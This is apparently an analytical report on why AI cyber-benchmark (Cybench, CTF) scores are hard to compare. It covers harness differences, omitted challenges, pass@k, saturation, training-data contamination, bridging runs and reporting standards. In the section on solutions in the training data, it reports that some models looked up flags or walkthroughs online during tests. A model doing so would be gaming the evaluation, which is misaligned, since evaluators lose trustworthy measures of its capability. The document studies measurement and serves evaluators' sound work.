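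Models with the same score can therefore have very different success rates per attempt. Code World Model scored 25% with ten attempts per challenge, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 25% on HAL with one attempt. Ten attempts can raise a success rate at most tenfold, so Code World Model's pass@1 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 25%.

The scoring rules differ too. The original test allows one submission, though a flag that appears in a command's output also counts. The Inspect version allows three submissions, ignores capitalisation, and accepts an answer that contains the flag among other text. Evaluators can also choose between an "easy" and a "hard" prompt, which, according to *Capture the Flags* (2026), differ in how much information they give the model. *Beyond Success Rate* used the hard prompt, while *Capture the Flags* used the easy one for its two Cybench challenges, which were already difficult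 enough for its purposes.

*CT0* reports two kinds of Cybench score and warns against comparing them. On whole challenges with three attempts, the company's own model, alias3, solved 28 of 33 (85%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 (82%). The paper's main results come from 171 intermediate questions, with a single attempt and a small budget for each. The strongest model in that comparison answered 56.1%. In 2024, models scored higher on the questions than on whole challenges, so how the two scores relate depends on the budget as well as the model.

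Harnesses still produce large differences. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports which of 33 Cybench challenges were solved in each of four harnesses. The totals were 15, 15, 10 and 7, and 17 challenges were solved in at least one harness. An evaluator could therefore report 21% with the weakest harness, 45% with either of the best two, or 52% by combining the results of all four. The table of solved challenges doesn't list the model used in each harness, so part of the spread may come from the models.

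### The same models on two leaderboards

Cybench defines the scores on its own leaderboard only as the success rate without guidance. TakeoverBench, a site that collects benchmark results, reproduces these scores. Six models appear under matching names on both TakeoverBench and HAL. The table gives the number of challenges solved, out of 40.

| Model | Cybench's leaderboard | HAL |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4 | 8 |
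| o3-mini | 9 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 | 7 |
| o1-mini | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0 |

Four of the six differ by at most one challenge, which is surprisingly close for tests by separate groups. But the exceptions affect rankings. On Cybench's leaderboard, o1-preview solved half as many challenges as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on HAL it solved one more.

Chance could explain the o1-preview result. If the model gained four challenges on HAL and lost none, all four changes would go the same way by chance one time in eight. HAL's repeat runs suggest that totals can be fairly stable, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini were each run twice and got the same score both times, 17.5% and 7.5% respectively. The 2024 harness may also have lowered o1-preview's score, since it kept only the last three responses in memory. Llama's fall to zero might be due to a difference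 in the model itself, because HAL tested a version labelled "Turbo".

HAL also reports the cost of each run. GPT-4.5 solved seven challenges for about $266, while o3-mini solved ten for about $6. HAL had to estimate o3-mini's price, but the gap is far too large for an error in that estimate to matter.

The number of challenges alone can make scores differ. Cybench's leaderboard lists a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 55%, while Anthropic reports 60% on 37 challenges. Sixty percent of 37 is about 22 challenges, and 22 out of Cybench's 40 is 55%. The two figures could describe the same results if the leaderboard counts the three missing challenges as failures, but that is only a guess.

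### What leaving out challenges does to a score

Solving 30 challenges gives a score of 75% on a set of 40, 86% on a set of 35 and 91% on a set of 33. But a model that solves 30 of the full 40 scores 86% on a set of 35 only if it fails all five omitted challenges. If it solves all five, it scores 25 of 35, or 71%.

If the evaluator picked the five at random, the expected score would stay at 75%, and about 99% of the possible selections would give a score within five points of 75%. But evaluators don't choose at random. Anthropic attributes its omissions to "infrastructural constraints", and also mentioned timing in its earlier cards. Challenges that need several servers or a long computation are presumably the most likely to cause such problems. They could be harder than average, but a simple challenge may also rely on software that no longer installs properly.

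Anthropic doesn't name the challenges it left out, but *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* lists its 33 challenges in tables. They include Robust CBC, the cryptography challenge that took the first human team almost 25 hours, so the researchers didn't simply drop the hardest. They don't include the login challenge with the leaked password, which had a recorded first-solve time of 52 minutes and which none of the eight models solved without guidance in 2024.

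Two subsets of the same size may also contain different challenges. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection that incorporates Cybench, lists 35 Cybench challenges, and Anthropic also ran 35 for Mythos Preview. Neither source gives evidence that the two sets match.

When the missing challenges are unknown, a reader can at least calculate the possible range on the full set. For a score *s* on *m* challenges, it is

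$$\frac{ms}{40}\;\le\;\text{score on all 40}\;\le\;\frac{ms+(40-m)}{40}$$

GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 challenges, which corresponds to a score between 67.5% and 85% on all 40 with the same attempts and budget. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of its challenges, which corresponds to a score between 87.5% and 100%.

### Anthropic's scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview

Anthropic was already citing Cybench as evidence of progress when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That model scored 17.5% on one of the two leaderboards and 20% on the other. Anthropic later began running each challenge many times because it believes repeated runs better represent a motivated attacker or defender.

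The table gives the pass@1 scores in four later system cards. A dash means the card doesn't report a score for that model. The last row comes from a chart in the Mythos Preview card.

| System card | Challenges | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 39 | 60% | 82% | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 37 | 60% | 79% | – | 93% | – |
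| Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 37 | – | – | 90% | 93% | – |
| Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | 35 | – | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 has three different scores. If the 37 challenges were among the original 39, dropping two can't by itself explain the fall from 82% to 79%. Even if Opus 4.5 had solved both dropped challenges every time, its score on the remaining 37 would still have been above 80%. Anthropic must also have changed something else, perhaps by running new rollouts.

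Anthropic gives a possible reason for the later rise to 89% in the Mythos Preview card. It says its scores may differ from earlier ones because it found that the checker had marked some correct flags as wrong. The smaller challenge set may also have contributed. But dropping two more challenges could only have raised Opus 4.6's score from 93% to less than 99%, so the new grading or new rollouts must account for some of its increase to 100%.

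These revisions change the apparent progress between models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are tied at 100% in the Mythos Preview card, which uses the corrected grading and the same 35 challenges for both. If each model's score is taken from its own card, Mythos Preview appears to lead by seven points, 100% to 93%.

The revisions probably also explain why secondary sources disagree about Opus 4.6's score. AI World describes the near-perfect score as pass@30, while other summaries give the model 100% at pass@1. AI World is right about the original result, since Anthropic reports an average pass@1 of 93%, and 100% with 30 trials, in the model's own card. The 100% at pass@1 comes from the later card, after the grading corrections.

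The distinction matters for judging reliability because Opus 4.6, with an average of 93% over 37 challenges, could have failed two of them in 29 of 30 attempts each and still scored 100% at pass@30.

The overall upward trend is still clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven or eight of 40 challenges, and Mythos Preview would score at least 87.5% on the full set even if it failed every challenge that Anthropic left out. How much of the gain comes from the model itself is less certain, because Anthropic's harness may be more effective than those used for the older scores.

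### What a perfect score can no longer show

Anthropic first called Cybench saturated in the Opus 4.6 card, because the model succeeded in nearly every attempt. Anthropic called it saturated again after testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 90% at pass@1 and 100% at pass@30. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the benchmark no longer informative enough about the best models and was deciding whether to keep reporting CTF results.

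A perfect score shows that a model can solve these challenges reliably. Mythos Preview made ten attempts at each of 35 challenges and never failed. The 95% upper limit for its average failure rate on those challenges is about 0.9%. The result is weaker evidence about any one challenge, because a model that solves a challenge 75% of the time would succeed in all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

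But a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the challenges could become before the model started to fail. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both score 100% on Cybench, yet Anthropic reports 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which models must reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description.

More attempts make the problem worse. At pass@30, Sonnet 4.6 ties with Opus 4.6 on Cybench, while pass@1 separates them by three points. Alias Robotics saw a similar result with only three attempts. *CT0* concludes that its whole-challenge test stopped separating the strongest models, and a lead of 28 to 27 is no evidence that one is better. *CT0* switches to single attempts at the intermediate questions, which brings scores well below the ceiling again, but those results can't be added to the old series.

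### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Saturation also confused the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to explain why some people thought the two models were about equally good at hacking.

Part of the answer is that evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos Preview under one name. One was an early checkpoint, a copy saved before the model was finished. The other was the version Anthropic gave in April 2026 to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Epoch found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was much stronger. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal based on early results were right about the early version, but wrong to apply that conclusion to the April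 version.

The other cause was that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version were close to saturated. Suppose one model fails 3% of attempts and another fails 0.5%. The first fails six times as often, but their scores, 97% and 99.5%, look almost the same. With 350 attempts each, the models would fail about ten times and two times, and a few grading errors could erase that difference.

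Harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a clear gap. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval, 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

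Epoch takes its Cybench scores from the benchmark's leaderboard and treats them as average pass@1, although the leaderboard doesn't show how many attempts or challenges each score is based on. Any inconsistencies in these scores probably have little effect on the result for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch, much of the model's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a test on financial contracts, while Cybench scores were already so close to the maximum that they could show almost no difference.

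### Solutions in the training data

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues could largely rule out memorised solutions for all but one of the models they tested. Those models' training data ended in December 2023, and almost half of the challenges, which dated from 2022 to 2024, were released after that. Nearly all the successes were on these newer challenges. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, so they couldn't tell whether it had memorised solutions.

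That protection no longer holds. The competition organisers published detailed write-ups, and Zhang and colleagues put the benchmark online in 2024 with a working solution for every challenge. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on public internet data up to May 2025, so the data could have included solutions to all 40 challenges. This gives newer models an advantage that most of the original eight didn't have, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 remembered any of the solutions.

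Models can also look up solutions during the test. CAISI searched the transcripts of 11 models on all 40 challenges and found three cases in which GPT-5 used a flag or walkthrough from the internet, one in which o3 did, and none for the other nine models. If GPT-5 had made only one attempt at each challenge, three such cases would add at most 7.5 percentage points to its score. Looking up a solution leaves a visible trace, such as a command that downloads a write-up, but remembering one may not. The search therefore provides little evidence about whether solutions were in the models' training data.

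Opus 4.6 solved all 37 of its Cybench challenges at least once in 30 trials. It never solved two cryptography challenges and two pwn challenges in Anthropic's wider collection, which includes Cybench, so those four must come from outside Cybench. Public solutions may have helped the model on Cybench, but Anthropic designed its own challenges to be substantially harder than public ones, so difficulty could explain the results equally well.

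A better check would use new challenges of similar difficulty. Anthropic did something like this for InterCode-CTF, the high-school collection, by writing additional challenges that couldn't have been in the training data, and concluded that Claude's improvement was genuine. Its later system cards report no similar test for Cybench, so memorised solutions could account for an unknown part of the rise to 100%.

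## How can scores be linked when the harness changes?

Developers often upgrade the harness when they release a new model. Comparing the new score with the old one then mixes up how much better the new model is in the same setup with how much more the best available combination of model and harness can do now. Someone who wants to know whether training has made a model a better hacker needs to know the first, and someone who has to defend a network the second.

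### The same harness for every model, or the best one for each

A same-setup comparison requires a fixed harness, such as the one ExploitBench uses for its set of browser flaws. If every model gets the same prompts, tools and limits, a difference in scores must come from the models, from chance, or from how well the harness suits each model.

Some harnesses seem to suit their own developer's models. *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, by the cloud security company Wiz, covers 257 challenges and several ready-made harnesses. Google's Gemini CLI averaged 39.9% with Gemini models and 18.8% with others. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 37.5% with Claude models and 28.5% with others. If Gemini models were simply better than Claude models, both harnesses should have done better with Gemini. But the averages for other models may include weaker models from developers besides Google and Anthropic,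 which would exaggerate the advantage of using a harness with its own developer's models.

A fixed harness can also hold back newer models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both features and recommends that evaluators test with them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had chosen a plain harness to make models' weaknesses more visible and comparisons fairer.

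OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is good for risk assessments, because an attacker can use the same features. ExploitGym takes this approach and runs each model in the harness its developer recommends. But the scores mix progress in models with progress in engineering. If a developer spends weeks tuning a harness for its new model and copies the old model's score from an earlier report, it may find a large gain even if the old model would have benefited just as much from the same tuning.

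The best harness for a model may also not exist yet when the model comes out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A model may therefore become more useful to attackers long after its release.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results for 18 models on the HAL leaderboard, suggest that evaluators who want to predict performance in ordinary use should test all models with the harness people will use. To estimate the most a model can do, they suggest trying several harnesses and taking the best result. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because it is partly luck. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on practice challenges and reporting the score on different ones.

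### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer has two models and two harnesses, and could run all four combinations.

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| New model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Gain from the new model | 10 points | 18 points | |

The developer tested the old model on the old harness and now tests the new model on the new harness. It reports a 30-point rise, from 40% to 70%. But the new model scores only 10 points higher than the old model when both use the old harness, and only 18 points higher when both use the new harness.

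The two gains differ because the new model benefits more from the new harness. The new harness might use compaction, for example, and the new model might write more useful summaries. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

$$(70-52)-(50-40)=8\text{ points}$$

The published gain consists of 10 points from changing the model on the old harness, 12 points from changing the harness with the old model, and 8 points that appear only when both change. Crediting those 8 points to either the model or the harness would be arbitrary. Splitting them equally gives 14 points for the model and 16 for the harness, but neither figure is a gain that anyone would observe in a test.

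Now suppose the developer makes one bridging run, testing the old model on the new harness. The old model scores 52%, so the new model is 18 points better on that harness. This is a valid same-setup comparison, but the three known scores don't determine the interaction, which also depends on how the new model would have scored on the old harness. If it would have scored 58%, its lead would be 18 points on both harnesses and there would be no interaction. If it would have scored 50%, its lead on the old harness would be only 10 points, and the interaction would be 8 points.

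A developer who concludes from the bridging run that the new harness adds 12 points, and so subtracts 12 from the new model's 70%, would estimate its score on the old harness at 58%, which is 8 points too high. The only way to be sure of that score is to run the new model on the old harness as well.

Even four scores may not be enough, because each has its own sampling noise. In the earlier invented tier of 40 challenges, with 16 rollouts each, one pass@12 score had noise of about ±7 points. If all four scores were that noisy, the interaction would have noise of about ±14 points. With 32 rollouts per challenge it would still be about ±9, so an 8-point interaction could be due to chance.

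Near the top of the scale, the interaction between model and harness also depends on how gains are measured. Suppose the new harness raises the old model's score from 80% to 90%, and the new model scores 90% on the old harness. An equal gain in percentage points would take the new model to 100%. But the old model's odds of success rose from 4:1 to 9:1, and the same proportional increase would take the new model's odds from 9:1 to about 20:1, or a score of about 95%. If the new model does score 95%, there is a negative interaction in percentage points but almost none in odds.

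### How much harnesses matter across many models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between similarly strong models. They propose testing a grid of models and harnesses and splitting the variance of the scores *B* into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B)=\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big)+\mathrm{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{interaction})$$

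The first part measures how much the models' averages differ, and the second does the same for the harnesses. In the two-by-two example, the models average 46% and 60%, and the harnesses 45% and 61%. The model accounts for 42% of the variance, the harness for 55% and the interaction for 3%. Yet the interaction nearly doubles the new model's lead, from 10 to 18 points, so a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on one comparison.

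The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved to Claude Code. Adding a weak model would increase the share attributed to the model, and adding a poor harness would increase the share attributed to the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the effect of model selection by limiting their claim to models of comparable strength.

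Many comparisons of harnesses also rely on single runs, so part of the difference may be noise. Liu and Han (2026) measured this noise in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same model typically disagreed on 13% of tasks, whether or not the harness had changed. Runs of different models disagreed on 26%.

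No harness was consistently best. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, the results ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points. But a harness called OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with one model, and with another model it led one of them by 14 points on the hardest tasks. OpenCode's deficit seems to come mainly from responses that reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after such a response, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed.

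Small tests can easily miss such effects. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks and one attempt at each, they would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Cybench has only 40 challenges, although repeated rollouts would help.

Other studies also find small differences between well-developed harnesses:

- METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own, more general harnesses. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat the general harness 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to a coin toss. Codex beat it 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.
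- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. The scores for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A tight token budget could turn that difference in cost into a difference in score.
- *Beyond Final Scores* compares three models in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that the ranking of the models stayed the same. The best of three attempts changed by at most 0.035, while the average of three rose by as much as 0.055 for one model. A new harness may likewise affect pass@1 more than pass@12 if it mainly makes a model more consistent on challenges it can already solve.

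Averages over several models can hide larger effects on individual ones. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on compliance with banking rules. The harness averages ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But one model ranked first in a harness that added a reviewer (93.6%) and last in a harness where it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The evidence that harness effects differed between models was suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.07).

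Changing the harness seems most likely to have a large effect on scores when one harness lacks something a model needs, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The small differences between mature coding harnesses may therefore not carry over to CTF tests. Wiz Research found that some models' scores differed by more than 40 points between harnesses, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reports that results varied by up to a factor of 2.6 depending on how the harness and model were matched, in contests where systems attack and defend at the same time.

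### Bridging runs on several older models

Bridging runs on several older models can show whether a harness helps them all equally. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 40% on the old harness, and 13%, 26% and 52% on the new one. The gains are 3, 6 and 12 points, so subtracting 12 points from every new score would be wrong. Each score rose by 30% of its old value. If the same held for a new model that scores 70% on the new harness, it would have scored about 54% on the old one. This estimate is closer to the 50% in the two-by-two example than the 58% from a single bridging run. It is still about four points too high because the 30% increase doesn't hold for the new model, which is stronger than any of the three.

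It helps to include models from several developers and of different strengths, with at least one close to the new model. The evaluator should also rerun an old model on the old harness. If the model no longer gets its original score, something besides the harness may have changed, such as a software package or the model version the developer supplies.

Where possible, evaluators should change the harness and the challenges at different times. OpenAI's rescoring of o1-preview was a bridging run, but it didn't show what had raised the scores.

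### Anchor challenges and results for each challenge

When an evaluator replaces some of the challenges, the ones that stay the same can link the old test to the new. These are called anchors. Suppose a test has 40 challenges and its successor keeps 25 of them. An old model scores 60% on the old test, and a new model scores 50% on the new one. On the 25 anchors, however, the old model solves 14 and the new model 18. The overall score fell by 10 points even though the new model did 16 points better on the shared challenges. (A net gain of four challenges could still be chance.)

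Anchor challenges must keep the same files, servers and scoring rules. They should also cover all challenge types and a wide range of difficulty, so that some of them still separate the models. Old anchors can favour newer models, since solutions may have appeared in their training data. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping the anchors private and regularly comparing them with new challenges of similar difficulty.

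Models that never attempted the same full test can still be compared through item response theory, which places models and challenges on one scale. If an evaluator fits the old and new tests separately, each fit has its own arbitrary zero. The average change in the difficulty *b* of the *A* anchors gives the shift between the two scales:

$$d=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A}\left(b_j^{\text{new}}-b_j^{\text{old}}\right)$$

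The evaluator then subtracts *d* from all the new abilities and difficulties. If the changes for four anchors are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.1, the last one needs checking before the evaluator calculates the average, since its server may have broken. (This simple version assumes that both scales use units of the same size.)

Anchors alone can't correct for a new harness, because the method assumes that each anchor is equally hard in both tests. If the new harness makes every challenge easier, the calculation overstates the new models' ability. Bridging runs are still necessary to separate the effect of the harness from the ability of the models. CAISI analysed results for 22 models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variance among its sources. With enough bridging runs, the same kind of analysis could include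 a term for each harness.

Having results for each challenge also reduces the number of rollouts needed after a repair. If an evaluator fixes four broken challenges in a set of 40, it can rerun the older models on just those four, which takes 64 rollouts per model instead of 640. If only the flag checker was wrong, rescoring the saved answers may be enough, provided the mistake didn't end any rollouts early.

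A change in statistical method can change scores without new rollouts or repairs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. METR could apply the correction to both old and new models because it had kept the underlying results.

### When an old model is no longer available

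Developers eventually withdraw old models, and outside evaluators can then no longer run them on a new harness to link the scores. The best solution is to do these bridging runs before developers withdraw the model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download the files and keep a copy.

If two models can no longer be run on the same harness, an evaluator can sometimes link their scores through a third model that was run on both. Suppose model A scored 30% and model B 45% on the old harness, and B scores 55% and model C 75% on the new one. Adding the 15-point and 20-point gains suggests that C is 35 points better than A. But this assumes that the gap between A and B would be the same on the new harness. Each link also adds noise. If each gain has sampling noise of ±10 points, the total has about ±14.

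Saved results from the old model still allow comparisons on anchor challenges, but only if the harness hasn't changed much. Otherwise it is better to end the old series and start a new one than to join the scores with an unexplained adjustment.

### How METR re-measured older models

METR faced most of these problems when it updated the tests behind its time horizons. It expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It also updated 53 tasks, which left 102 unchanged, and moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

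METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. One version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Estimates generally fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

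METR tested three models with both task suites on both systems to find out how much of the change came from the software. The table shows the models' 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. Some of these differences are surely noise, since the 95% interval for o3 on the old tasks in Vivaria ran from 49 to 171 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes between its old and new estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

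Those wide intervals account for variation in which tasks were selected, so METR also made a paired comparison of the two systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old suite.

Some models were also hard or impossible for METR to rerun. It tested o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but still used Vivaria. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates and joined them to the new series. The combined trend since 2019 still has a doubling time of about 196 days, but the reused estimates make this a weaker check on the change than a full re-measurement would be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old and new series separate and labels each one.

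### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the benchmark's semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

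| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores are each harness's best result, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the other. They come from different reasoning settings, so the 37-point gap isn't purely an effect of the harness. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

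Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The gain within that harness is therefore about 55 points, not 92.

The two-by-two table is missing Sol's score in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't be used instead, because it comes from the public games and from OpenAI's own version of the harness. Without the missing score, we can't tell how much more Astra benefits from the adapter than Sol does. Even with it, Astra's score is so close to the maximum that part of any difference would be hidden.

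ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and the Provider Adapter to test what each model can do with its developer's own features. It has decided to publish both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes them.

### What a report needs to state

Readers can judge whether two CTF scores are comparable only if the evaluator describes both tests. In 2025, few developers did this for their safety tests. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI stated *k* for their CTF scores and described some of the tools they used. Google DeepMind and Meta gave no similar details about repeated attempts or tools, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests.

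Several groups have since worked on reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a checklist for reports on dangerous capabilities, but only for chemistry and biology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, also covers AI agents and gives guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves tests of agents out of its best-practice document, saying that they raise extra issues, including harness design and the configuration of the isolated test environment.

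For a CTF score, a useful report would contain at least the following.

| What to state | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, reasoning effort, and any special training or missing safeguards |
| Harness | Name and version, prompts, memory management, and changes since the last test |
| Attempts | *n*, *k* and the formula for the estimator |
| Budgets | Limits on turns, tokens, time and money, and how many rollouts reached them |
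| Tools | Installed software, internet access and any blocked sites |
| Challenges | Version of the set, repairs, exclusions and the reason for each exclusion |
| Scoring | Number of flag submissions allowed, and how the evaluator treats leaked or looked-up flags |
| Refusals and faults | Number of rollouts affected, and whether they count as failures |
| Results | Number of rollouts and successes on each challenge |

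The last row is the most useful for linking scores. An entry might record that challenge 17, version 3, had 16 rollouts and two successes, and that the model refused once and ran out of tokens four times. A reader could use this entry to calculate a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@12 of 95%, or leave the challenge out if a later test had changed it. With such entries for two models, the reader could also make a paired comparison.

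An evaluator can publish these counts without revealing private challenges if it gives each challenge a permanent anonymous label. If some details are still too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the report.

Developers should also say what changed when they correct a published score. After Astra's release, OpenAI's announcement first listed Sol at 5.5% on ExploitBench and later at 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher figure came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't use. A reader who saw only one version of the page could not have known that Sol's score had doubled without a change to the model.
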